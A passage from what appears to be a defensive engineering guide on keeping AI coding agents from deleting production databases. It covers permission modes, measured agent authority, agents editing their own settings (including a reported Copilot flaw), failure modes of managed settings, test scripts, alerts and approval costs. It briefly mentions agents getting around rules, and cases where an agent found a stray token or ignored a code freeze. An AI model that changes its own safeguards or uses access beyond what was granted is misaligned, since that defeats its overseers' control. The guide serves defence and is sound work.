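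In this incident, waiting for a person added no delay. An agent with the emergency role could have renamed the damaged database at 03:07, but it would still have had to wait until 03:31 for the copy. The engineer did her checks while the restore was running.

If she had slept through the call and opened the request at 03:40, the same steps would have brought the shop back at 04:07, 24 minutes later than they did. The monitoring system should therefore phone the deputy if the engineer doesn't answer within five minutes.

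At the review, the team asks why the clean-up job could empty that table and whether the renaming should become a playbook. A playbook could check that the copy is complete, swap the two names and leave both databases protected. The agent could then make this repair on its own next time, though the team would have to decide whether it trusts the agent to tell a damaged database from a payment outage.

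## Checking what the agent can do alone, including to its own settings

Once the company has split the permissions and chosen an approver, it needs to find out whether the agent can still delete the orders alone. The company can't rely only on the name of the agent's *permission mode*, the setting that determines which actions the agent takes without asking. A name such as Plan or Ask for approval describes how the developer expects people to use the mode, and the agent may be able to do much more than the name suggests.

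### What three coding agents could do in each mode

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues measured this for three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Anomaly's OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as reading a file of credentials or deleting a file outside the agent's *workspace*, the folder it works in. They defined each outcome by its result, whatever tool produces it. For example, replacing a credential counts only if the new one is active and the old one has stopped working.

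They then read each product's source code and ran tests with synthetic data to find the smallest sufficient set for each outcome. Two figures summarise each configuration. Let *N* be the number of outcomes on the list, *A* the number of those outcomes the configuration can achieve at all, and *s*(*x*) the number of parties in the smallest sufficient set for outcome *x*.

Coverage = *A* / *N*

Average participants = (sum of *s*(*x*) over the *A* achievable outcomes) / *A*

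In Codex's Ask for approval mode, 597 of the 599 outcomes were achievable, so coverage is 0.997. The agent could bring about 318 of those 597 alone and needed the user for the other 279, so the average is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or 1.47.

| Configuration | Achievable outcomes | One party | Two parties | Three parties | Average participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval or Approve for me | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.47 |
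| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.86 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.84 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with model review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.67 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.99 |
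| Gemini, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini, Plan with model review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.95 |

Full Access added only two outcomes to those Codex could reach, but it let the agent reach on its own the 279 outcomes that had required a second party.

OpenCode and Gemini both have a Plan mode, meant for working out a change before making it. OpenCode's agent could achieve the same 537 outcomes on its own in Plan mode as in Build mode, which is meant for making changes. Gemini's Plan mode allowed only 76. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the built-in file editor but leaves the command line available, while Gemini's removes the command line.

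Codex's two approval modes have identical figures, but in "Approve for me" the second party is a reviewing model, so all 597 outcomes can happen without a person. The reviewing model could also cause 134 outcomes by itself, 104 of them reads. A company that doesn't accept a model as an approver should treat "Approve for me" as a mode in which the system can act alone.

### Spawned agents

Many coding agents can start other agents to share the work. To see whether this divides authority or copies it, Chen and colleagues scored each participant on 599 outcomes and averaged the results. For each outcome, a participant gets 1/*d*, where *d* is the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that includes that participant, or 0 if no minimal sufficient set does. The main Codex agent in Ask for approval mode averages (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764.

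An agent that Codex spawned in this mode also scored 0.764, and the main agent's score stayed the same. OpenCode's Explore agent, whose job is to look through code, scored 0.896, the same as its main agent. In both cases, spawning copied the main agent's authority. Dividing authority lowers the first holder's score. In Gemini's Yolo mode, for example, requiring review by a model reduced the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468.

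### How far the figures apply

The measurements cover particular versions from the summer of 2026. If the tests missed a route, the products are less separated than the table suggests. The averages also give every outcome equal weight and don't show which outcomes the agent can cause alone, so a company worried about one database should check whether deleting it is among them.

Any company can use one of the study's rules in its own check. Chen and colleagues treated a service that was already signed in as part of the agent's surroundings, so the agent could use it without involving anyone else. By the same reasoning, an AWS session left open on a developer's laptop counts as something the agent can use alone.

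They also found that some checks on individual commands in Codex and OpenCode did not reliably require the second party's approval, and reported this privately to both developers. In Codex, the agent could delete files in its own workspace without review, but deleting files outside it still required a second party because Codex runs commands in a *sandbox*, an operating-system limit on what a running command can reach. OpenCode does not sandbox commands, so its agent could delete files outside the workspace without review.

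Anthropic similarly warns that a Claude Code permission rule denying a command covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends the sandbox for file and network limits that don't depend on how a command is worded.

### The agent's own settings are protective toggles

An agent shouldn't be able to change its permission mode, its list of commands that need no approval or its sandbox on its own, because all three are protective settings. In 2025, GitHub's coding agent Copilot had a flaw that let it change its own approval setting.

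A coding agent usually runs under the developer's own account. The developer can edit the files that hold the agent's settings, so the agent can too unless something prevents it.

Claude Code and Codex both try to prevent an agent from changing its own settings. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists protected paths, which include Claude Code's own settings folder and the files that run when a command line starts. A developer can't pre-approve writes to these paths with an allow rule in a settings file. Codex's default sandbox limits writing to the workspace. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it also makes the workspace's `.codex` settings folder read-only if the folder already exists.

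Each product's most permissive mode turns off these protections. In Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode, writes to protected paths go through immediately, and Codex's full-access option removes both the sandbox and the approvals. An agent run this way for one afternoon could change the settings that are supposed to restrict it the next day.

The most permissive mode, `bypassPermissions`, can affect a session even when it isn't on. If someone starts Claude Code in a terminal with that mode available and then switches to plan mode, Claude Code instructs the model not to edit anything but doesn't enforce the instruction. Any edit the model attempts goes ahead without a permission prompt.

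An instruction typed into the conversation is weaker still, as Jason Lemkin's code freeze showed. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model blocks actions that the user has ruled out in conversation. But the program condenses long conversations and may drop the message containing the instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

### Who can write the settings file

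Both products read settings from several places. The locations below are for Linux.

| Where the settings are | Who can change them | Can the agent change them? |
|---|---|---|
| In the project: `.claude/settings.json` or `.codex/config.toml` | Anyone who can edit the project | Yes, unless its current mode prevents it |
| In the developer's home folder: `~/.claude/settings.json` or `~/.codex/config.toml` | The developer | Yes, unless its current mode prevents it |
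| In a system folder: `/etc/claude-code/managed-settings.json` or `/etc/codex/requirements.toml` | Administrators of the machine | Only with administrator rights |
| On the provider's servers | The organisation's administrators | No, but the settings may fail to arrive |

The first row needs care because a stranger may have written the project. Codex loads a project's settings only if the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. Claude Code ignores a project file that sets the starting mode of a session to auto or `bypassPermissions`.

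A company uses organisation-managed settings, in the last two rows, to stop the agent from changing these toggles. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, they override every other level, except in a few cases where a developer's stricter value still applies. A short file for Claude Code could look like this.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true,
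  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The first setting blocks the mode that runs without prompts. The second makes Claude Code ignore permission rules in any file that the developer or the agent can edit. Without this setting, the list of commands that need no approval can grow over time, because a developer who answers a prompt with "don't ask again" can add a permanent rule. The last two settings turn on the sandbox and stop Claude Code from retrying blocked commands outside it.

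The equivalent for Codex takes two lines.

```toml
allowed_approval_policies = ["untrusted", "on-request"]
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
```

These lines rule out running without approvals and running without a sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows that the company applies the second line to its own use of Codex. An administrator has to put these lines in the *requirements* file. Codex also has a *managed defaults* file, but OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explained in June 2026 that this file only sets starting values, which users can change during a session.

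### How managed settings can fail

The system file offers no protection if the agent has administrator rights. Anthropic points out that a developer who is an administrator on the machine can edit the file, and so can an agent running as root in a container. On Windows machines that run Linux through WSL, ordinary users can write to `/etc/claude-code`.

File permissions can also be too strict. If an administrator makes the policy file readable only by root and no other managed source supplies a policy, Claude Code starts without one. A syntax error in the file is safer, because Claude Code then refuses to start.

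Settings from the provider's servers are easy to roll out but less dependable. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* calls them "a client-side control, not a security boundary". If a machine has never received the settings and the download fails, Claude Code by default usually runs without them, but the `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting makes it exit instead. Codex also continues without its cloud-managed requirements if the download fails and it has no valid saved copy. Automated jobs need a separate check, because a job that signs in with a Claude Console key belongs to a different organisation from the company's Team or Enterprise account and doesn't receive that account's settings.

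The `/status` command in Claude Code shows the source of the managed settings in use. If the company deployed a system file, it should show "Enterprise managed settings (file)". The label "(HKCU)" means the settings come from a part of the Windows registry that the user can edit.

Even when all this works, managed settings restrict only Claude Code. AWS permissions stay the same whichever mode Claude Code is in, so an agent with a powerful AWS key is dangerous in every mode that lets it run commands. The company should rely on the permissions in AWS and the database to protect the orders. The agent's own settings matter mainly because they can stop it from reading an engineer's key on the same computer.

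### A test procedure

The test covers the agent's credentials and settings, so a script rather than the agent should make the attempts. If an engineer asks the agent to delete the database, it may decline that day even if its permissions allow the deletion.

1. On the machine where the agent really works, list every identity it can reach.
2. Build a copy of the environment with the same policies, settings files and software versions, but with invented data.
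3. From the agent's account on the copy, attempt every change that the agent should not be able to make.
4. Check that each attempt failed, and that it failed for the right reason.
5. Repeat the test after any change to permissions.

The first step has to happen on the real machine because a forgotten key won't be on a fresh copy. The engineer checks the files and environment variables the agent can read, the roles it can take on, its database logins, the tools connected to it, and any pipeline or runbook it can start. The engineer then works out what else each identity can reach. This would have turned up the token that the PocketOS agent found. The engineer can remove a stray credential without testing it.

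The attempts should be run on a copy of production, because one that succeeds does real damage. The copy shouldn't hold any production credentials, in case the script names a production resource by mistake. It should get its policies from the same Terraform files as production, or the results may not apply to production.

Suppose the company has combined several of the earlier remedies. The agent can't modify or delete production databases, a playbook does the resizing, and a second account holds copies of the orders.

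| Attempt from the agent's account | What should refuse it |
|---|---|
| Turn off deletion protection on `orders` | AWS permissions |
| Delete `orders` after an engineer has turned protection off | AWS permissions |
| Change the `stage` tag on `orders` to `test` | AWS permissions |
| Take on the `resize-orders` or `orders-break-glass` role | The role's trust policy |
| Delete a copy of the orders in the second account | AWS permissions |
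| Drop or empty the table `shop.orders` | PostgreSQL |
| Apply a Terraform change that nobody approved | The pipeline |
| Edit the managed settings file | The operating system |
| Start a session without prompts or a sandbox | The managed settings |

In the second row, the engineer turns protection off first. Otherwise, RDS would refuse the deletion even if someone had forgotten to deny the permission, and nobody would notice the mistake until protection was off.

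An error message doesn't prove that the request was refused for lack of permission, because a request can also fail if the database name has a typo or the session has expired. The engineer should read each error, then make the same request with the removal credential. If it succeeds, the request was valid and only the agent's lack of permission stopped it. The script should also confirm that the agent can still resize the database through the playbook, since a policy that blocks everything would pass the other tests.

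The `codex sandbox` command runs any other command inside Codex's sandbox. The engineer can use it to try writing to a settings file and see whether the sandbox blocks the write.

"Any change to permissions" should include software updates and newly connected tools. Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code made auto mode the default for terminal sessions on every plan. Enterprise customers had previously started in Manual, which asks before most actions, so if they hadn't chosen a mode, a routine update changed what the agent could do without asking. A nightly script would catch such a change by the next morning.

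### Alerts when someone changes a toggle

A test shows what was possible on the day it ran, so the company also needs to know when someone changes a safeguard between tests. For deletion protection, it can use Elastic's alert rule on detection.fyi, which comes with advice to find out which identity made the change and whether maintenance explains it, then look for deletions or changes to backups around the same time.

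The rule reports only successful changes, so if the separation works, the agent's attempts will fail and nobody will hear about them. The company should add a second alert for any refused attempt by the agent's role to modify or delete a production database. The attempt may be an honest mistake, but an engineer should know that the agent tried to turn the protection off.

Elastic's rule also excludes changes made through Terraform and Pulumi, another infrastructure-as-code tool. This presumably reduces false alarms from planned work, but an agent that edits Terraform files could get protection turned off without triggering the alert. The exclusion is based on the name the calling program reports, regardless of which credential it uses. A company can limit the exclusion to the pipeline's own role, so that Terraform running under any other role still triggers an alert.

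Changes made through the pipeline then need their own check, ideally before they take effect. Terraform can export a plan as JSON. This command reads the plan with the query tool `jq` and fails if the plan would turn off protection on any database or destroy a protected one.

```
terraform show -json plan.out | jq -e '
  [ .resource_changes[]?
    | select(.change.before.deletion_protection == true
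         and .change.after.deletion_protection != true) ]
  | length == 0'
```

The pipeline should run the check between planning and applying, and stop for an engineer if the check fails. The agent must not be able to edit the check without review. Pulumi needs an equivalent check. As a backstop, the AWS compliance rule described earlier flags an unprotected database regardless of how it lost its protection.

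Changes to the agent's own settings should also trigger an alert. Claude Code can run a script, called a ConfigChange hook, when someone edits a local settings file, including the managed one. The hook can record a change to managed settings but not block it, and it doesn't run when settings arrive from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic offers an audit log for those settings, which records who made each change and on which device, with references to the old and new values.

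### When to call the separation complete

The company can call the separation complete for one named outcome, such as "the agent deletes the orders", when all of these are true:

1. The people who run the database, the cloud account and the pipeline have each checked the list of routes to that outcome.
2. Every forbidden attempt has failed for the expected reason, on the versions now in use.
3. Each refusal comes from something that the agent can't change, directly or through another identity.
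4. The holder of the removal credential has made the same changes successfully on the copy.
5. The alerts went off during the test and reached someone who could act on them.

The fourth condition is easy to skip, but an engineer who finds out in an emergency that the removal credential doesn't work may be tempted to give the agent wider access.

The third is the hardest to meet on developers' laptops, where many people have administrator rights. A company can still say the credentials for its orders database are separated if AWS and PostgreSQL block the forbidden actions and no engineer's key is on the laptop. It shouldn't say the same of the laptop's own files, because only the agent's settings protect them, and the agent may be able to change those settings.

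## Counting the cost in delay, refused work and approvals

Separating the two credentials burdens a company in four ways. Engineers spend time setting up and maintaining the split, agents and their users wait for approvals, the rules refuse some legitimate work, and approvers must give each request some of their limited attention. These burdens recur every year, while the loss that the separation prevents may never happen, so it helps to measure both on the same scale.

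### A break-even formula

Over a year, separation pays for itself when

*s* × *p* × *L* > *n* × *c* + *m*.

On the left, *p* is the chance that the acting credential would destroy protected data during the year, *L* is what that loss would cost, and *s* is the share of such losses that the separation prevents. On the right, *n* is the number of requests to remove a safeguard, *c* is the average cost of handling one, and *m* is the yearly cost of upkeep, including a share of the set-up cost.

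The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the company with the orders database handles 100 removal requests a year, about two a week, at $60 each, and spends $4,000 a year on upkeep. The separation then costs $10,000 a year. If losing the orders would cost $500,000 and the separation prevents 70% of such losses, it pays for itself when *p* exceeds 10,000 / (0.7 × 500,000), or about 2.9% a year, which is roughly one loss every 35 years.

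The $60 combines three of the four costs.

| Part of *c* | Assumption | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour | $25 |
| Waiting | Work held up until the engineer answers | $20 |
| Refused work | One legitimate request in ten refused, at $150 each | $15 |

The fourth cost, the $4,000, could consist of 60 hours of set-up spread over three years and 20 hours of maintenance a year, all at the same hourly rate.

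Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change from the example | Yearly cost | Separation pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | 2.9% |
| Workarounds halve *s* to 0.35 | $10,000 | 5.7% |
| 10 requests a year | $4,600 | 1.3% |
| 500 requests a year | $34,000 | 9.7% |
| A loss of only $50,000, because a copy in another account survives | $10,000 | 29% |

The company can count its requests and estimate the loss, but it will struggle to estimate *p*, because a clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. By a common rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in *N* years of operation, its yearly chance could still plausibly be as high as 3/*N*. The company would need about 105 years without a destructive mistake, or 105 similar agents running for a year each, before it could conclude that *p* is below 2.9%. It's more useful to ask whether the break-even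 figure looks low or high for an agent with this much access, and then try to lower it.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) gives a similar rule for a single decision. An agent should act on its own judgement, rather than pass the decision to a person, only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error). If the person's time costs $60 and an error costs $500,000, the agent would have to be 99.988% sure. The rule treats the person's answer as always correct, which overstates how reliable approvers are. Even so, hardly anyone would trust an agent to estimate its own confidence to a hundredth of a percentage point, so for production data it makes more sense to require approval every time than to let the agent decide when to ask.

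### Set-up and upkeep

Denying the agent one permission takes minutes, but the upkeep grows the more often the agent's work changes, because someone has to decide what each new task requires. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

Companies that build their own approval system take on more work. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, describes a design with four roles. A planner drafts actions, a gate rules on them, an executor carries out those that pass, and an auditor reviews the log. The system is 1,635 lines of Python and a policy file with 17 rules, so one engineer could plausibly maintain it. But one kind of log lookup took 164 milliseconds once the log held 50,000 entries, which a few hundred decisions a day would produce within a month or two. Changing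 how the system read the log cut this to under a millisecond. The log also lost almost 10% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, until Jing added a lock.

### Waiting for approval

Code review gives a rough idea of how long an agent's request might wait. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues suspect this was because reviewers had built up a backlog rather than because they were reading more slowly. These were public projects on GitHub, where nobody may be on duty, so a company with an engineer on call should respond faster.

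The cost of waiting for approval depends on what is delayed. An unused test database that costs 20 cents an hour adds $2.70 to the bill over 13.5 hours. Delaying a migration that three engineers need before they can continue costs far more over the same night. An approval queue should therefore show what each request is holding up, so that the approving engineer can answer the expensive ones first.

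DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, found in 2019 that approval by an external board or senior manager slowed delivery, and found no evidence that it led to fewer failed changes (*Streamlining change approval*). The finding covers software changes in general, most of which a team can reverse with another change, so it's weaker evidence about deletions. DORA still recommends that a second person, a colleague, review each change.

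An agent can also shorten the wait by asking early. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, with separate penalties for delay, for interrupting the person and for the time the person takes to answer. An agent that still has other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the answer may arrive while it is busy. In the model, ranking each agent's question separately cannot identify the best order for answering them, because every answer delays all the others. In 864 synthetic cases, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other had an average total penalty 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask.

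Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are always correct, and their agents ask for missing information rather than permission, but the point about timing still applies to approvals. If an agent is about to spend two days moving data to a new database, it can ask on the first morning to remove the old one. The engineer can then review the request without delaying the work, but should confirm the approval only after the move, when the approval page can show whether anything still uses the old database.

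### Legitimate work refused

Jing measured refusals with a benchmark of 313 cases, 54 of them ordinary tasks that the system should have allowed. The full design initially appeared to refuse 11 of the 54, or 20.4%. Five of those refusals were errors in the sandbox simulation, which had treated reading a file as writing one. The corrected figure is 6 of 54, or 11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.2% to 22.2%. One person built both the system and the benchmark and ran everything on a single Windows machine, so the rate at a company could easily be quite different.

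The refusal rate is less useful than the cause, which was a mismatch between the gate and the sandbox. The gate refused none of the 54 tasks, but the sandbox then blocked some of them. The gate allowed writing in the workspace and a temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed it only in the session's working directory. A company that combines AWS policies, database roles and a sandbox can have the same mismatch, and it can avoid many refusals by checking that all three permit the same actions.

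Failures caused by a bug can also be counted as refusals. In Jing's system, an undefined variable made two kinds of request fail every time, and the system recorded each failure as a refusal. The bug made the system look stricter, and therefore safer. This is another reason for a test script to include tasks that should succeed.

Other systems have much lower reported rates, partly because those rates count single operations or actions, and a task can take many. Microsoft's playbook system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. Anthropic reports that the model that reviews Claude Code's actions in auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless ones, in a sample of 10,000 from its own staff. If a harmless task takes 50 actions and each has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, about 18% of such tasks will be blocked at least once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*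 (2026) reports that at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, but it doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

A block in auto mode usually causes little delay, because the agent can try a safer way to do the same task. But an agent that needs a safeguard removed often has no legitimate alternative, so the work stops until a person answers.

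Some refusals affect services that nobody thought of when they turned on the safeguard. Microsoft lists several for its Azure locks.

| Lock | Work it stops |
|---|---|
| Delete lock on a resource group | New deployments fail once the history reaches 800 entries, because Azure can't clear old ones |
| Delete lock on a group with a machine learning workspace | Clusters can't remove idle machines, so the company keeps paying for them |
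| Read-only lock on a group with an automation account | No runbook can start |
| Read-only lock on a group with a web hosting plan | Nobody can add capacity |

A lock like the one in the runbook example is awkward for a company that relies on playbooks for its agent's routine changes, since that one lock could stop them all. These refusals also don't show up as removal requests, so someone has to notice the failed deployment and trace it to the lock, which may take longer than answering ten requests.

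### Approvals given by habit

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. To test whether people still notice dangerous commands, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

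Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with a live database. Still, the low catch rate matters, because an approver who doesn't read lowers *s* as well as wasting time. If the separation prevented only 13.6% of losses, the break-even chance in the example would rise from 2.9% to about 15%. If it prevented only 5%, the break-even chance would be 40%. The true share of losses prevented would be somewhat higher, since some agents would give up at the error message without asking anyone.

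The code reviewers that Yu and colleagues studied changed in a similar direction. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews of agent-written code, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Reviewers who became much more willing to approve also cut their comments the most. The agents' changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved.

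For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of those who answered, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the real figures are probably worse. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

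Many users eventually turn approval prompts off. Anthropic says 62% of users have either run Claude Code in the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that in 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31 reports, the user couldn't tell from the prompt what would happen. For instance, a prompt might show `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approval goes wrong.

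Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may be watching it instead of approving each step. Watching works when an agent goes wrong slowly, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

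### Why rare, specific requests cost less attention

Very few of an agent's actions need a person's approval. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions agents take through its programming interface, and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, and for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data to check its classifications. The sample also covers only one company's models.

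A company should require approval for removing safeguards as well as for the 0.8% of actions counted as irreversible. Each call is classified in isolation, so the 0.8% might not include turning off deletion protection, which is reversible but makes an irreversible deletion possible.

Approval prompts take little time individually, but they add up. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action took 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. If an agent made 1,000 calls a week and each needed approval, an engineer would spend over two hours a week answering prompts at that rate. Reviewing two requests a week to remove safeguards, at 15 minutes each, would take half an hour, and each request would get more than a hundred times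 as much attention as a prompt.

Eight seconds also wasn't enough for people to reliably catch actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Seven of the 18 actions did, and people who saw a prompt for every action still approved those seven 40% of the time. Twelve of 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

Letting people write rules in advance didn't solve this. Yan had another group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but this didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The participants didn't work in software,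 and no real accounts were at stake. For an agent's credential, it is probably better to settle as many cases as possible with firm refusals and keep "ask" for the few that need judgement.

Asking the model to decide when to prompt isn't a good way to make prompts rare either. Jing told three models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. On harmless tasks, Claude Opus 5 asked for confirmation in 28% of calls and a DeepSeek model in 63%. The models were also inconsistent, making the same decision on all five attempts in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

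Removal requests have to be informative as well as rare, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. A request needs to give the approver something to judge, such as the name of the database and when it last handled a query. Two findings suggest that people pay attention to what a request contains. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of permission prompts, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another design. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully than others. None of these studies tested rare removal requests directly, so the estimate that they would prevent 70% of losses remains a guess.

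### Lowering the bill

The company can avoid some delays and approvals by making requests unnecessary. Suppose 70 of its 100 yearly requests are to delete test databases. AWS's web console can turn deletion protection on by default, and that protection must be removed before a database can be deleted. The company can instead create short-lived test databases from a template that leaves protection off and deletes them after a few days. An engineer or the pipeline should decide what counts as a test database, because an agent could make the same mistake when labelling a database as when deleting it. Keeping test databases in a separate account makes them harder to confuse with other databases.

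The company can also protect fewer things in production. It needs to protect the orders, but it can rebuild a cache or a reporting table from them within an hour. On Azure, a delete lock on one resource prevents anyone from deleting the group that contains it. The company should therefore keep protected resources in a separate group, so that it can still delete the other resources as a group.

The engineer can review the remaining removals in batches. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes products, such as the coding agent Devin, in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. Similarly, the agent could submit a monthly list of databases to retire, with evidence for each.

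An engineer asked to approve a batch of forty databases may check the first five and approve the rest. DORA found that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches of changes less often, which is likely to make each release riskier. A batch should therefore be short, contain only one kind of removal, and let the engineer reject individual items. Urgent requests shouldn't have to wait for a batch.

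In the example, the three choices together cut the yearly cost by more than half.

| Choice | Requests and cost of each | Yearly cost with upkeep | Separation pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 at $60 | $10,000 | 2.9% |
| Leave test databases unprotected | 30 at $60 | $5,800 | 1.7% |
| Also stop protecting what the company can rebuild | 20 at $60 | $5,200 | 1.5% |
| Also batch the rest in fours | 5 at $120 | $4,600 | 1.3% |

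Most of the saving comes from the test databases. By the last row, upkeep accounts for $4,000 of the $4,600, so any further saving has to come from simplifying the rules.

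## Handling the pressure to work around the separation

When an engineer takes a day to answer a request to turn off deletion protection, whoever is waiting, perhaps a colleague with a deadline or the agent itself, has a reason to look for a workaround. Researchers who studied passwords and hospital medicines found that conscientious people get around rules that hold up their work, and agents have done something similar in recent tests.

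### Passwords on paper and barcodes on carts

Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire about passwords, about half of them from one technology company. They also interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm. Everyone who answered the question about writing passwords down said they did, but half the respondents left it blank, so the true share could be between 50% and 100%. One employee blamed the rule that made him change his password every month.

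That rule is supposed to limit the damage from a stolen password. Adams and Sasse concluded that it made the companies less secure overall, because people chose weaker passwords and disclosed them more often. People who got around one rule also came to respect the others less.

The technology company insisted on individual passwords so that its logs would show who had done what, but staff who worked in teams preferred to share them. Only one user had realised that the company could track him, and he used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that they would get the blame. At the construction firm, where security was poor and the threats were obvious, people looked after their own passwords very well. Adams and Sasse therefore advise companies to explain what a rule protects against instead of keeping the reasons secret.

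For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. The answers depended largely on how much compliance burdened the individual employee and how much it benefited them. According to Beautement and colleagues, people comply up to a certain point and then less and less, so an organisation should use this limited willingness where it matters most. If a company makes its engineers ask before deleting every test database, they may have little patience left for the rule about the orders. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, also found that people saw security as conflicting with productive work.

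These studies rely on self-reports, and none covered cloud administrators. The hospital research is closer to this problem because it describes how people defeat a check while appearing to carry it out. A nurse using a barcode system scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the system confirms that the right patient is getting the right drug. Koppel and colleagues (2008) documented 15 types of workaround and 31 causes, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. Some staff stuck patients' barcodes to a computer cart, and others scanned several patients' medicines in advance, then carried them all around on a cart. The system then records a successful scan, although nobody has checked the medicine against the patient in the bed.

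Newer research has found the same problem. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, which used observations from four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016, describes nurses working around shortcomings in the technology. A review of qualitative studies, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, found that the extra steps slowed some tasks, although some staff saved time compared with paper. Missing or faulty barcodes, inflexible design and poor maintenance also got in the way. The title of *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) refers to the tension of using workarounds to be a "good nurse". An engineer who skips an approval to get the shop back online may feel a similar tension.

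### The same shortcuts in administration

Four workarounds can undo the split between the acting and removal credentials.

| Workaround | Why it is tempting | What it does to the split |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving protection off for good | Nobody has to ask again next month | An agent that can delete the database needs only one call |
| Sharing the removal credential | Nobody has to wait for the engineer who holds it | Logs can't show who used it, and a copy may end up where the agent can read it |
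| Granting a standing exception | One request covers every future job | The agent can remove the safeguard whenever it likes |
| Running the agent with permission checks disabled | Nobody has to answer prompts | The agent can use anything it finds on the computer before a person notices |

Exceptions can also grow gradually. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role because it is quick to set up. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and instead of designing a new role, they grant a broader one than they intended. Microsoft warns especially against granting an Owner or Administrator role to get a pilot moving and never reducing it. On Azure, the Owner role includes permission to remove locks, so a team can combine the two credentials without deciding to.

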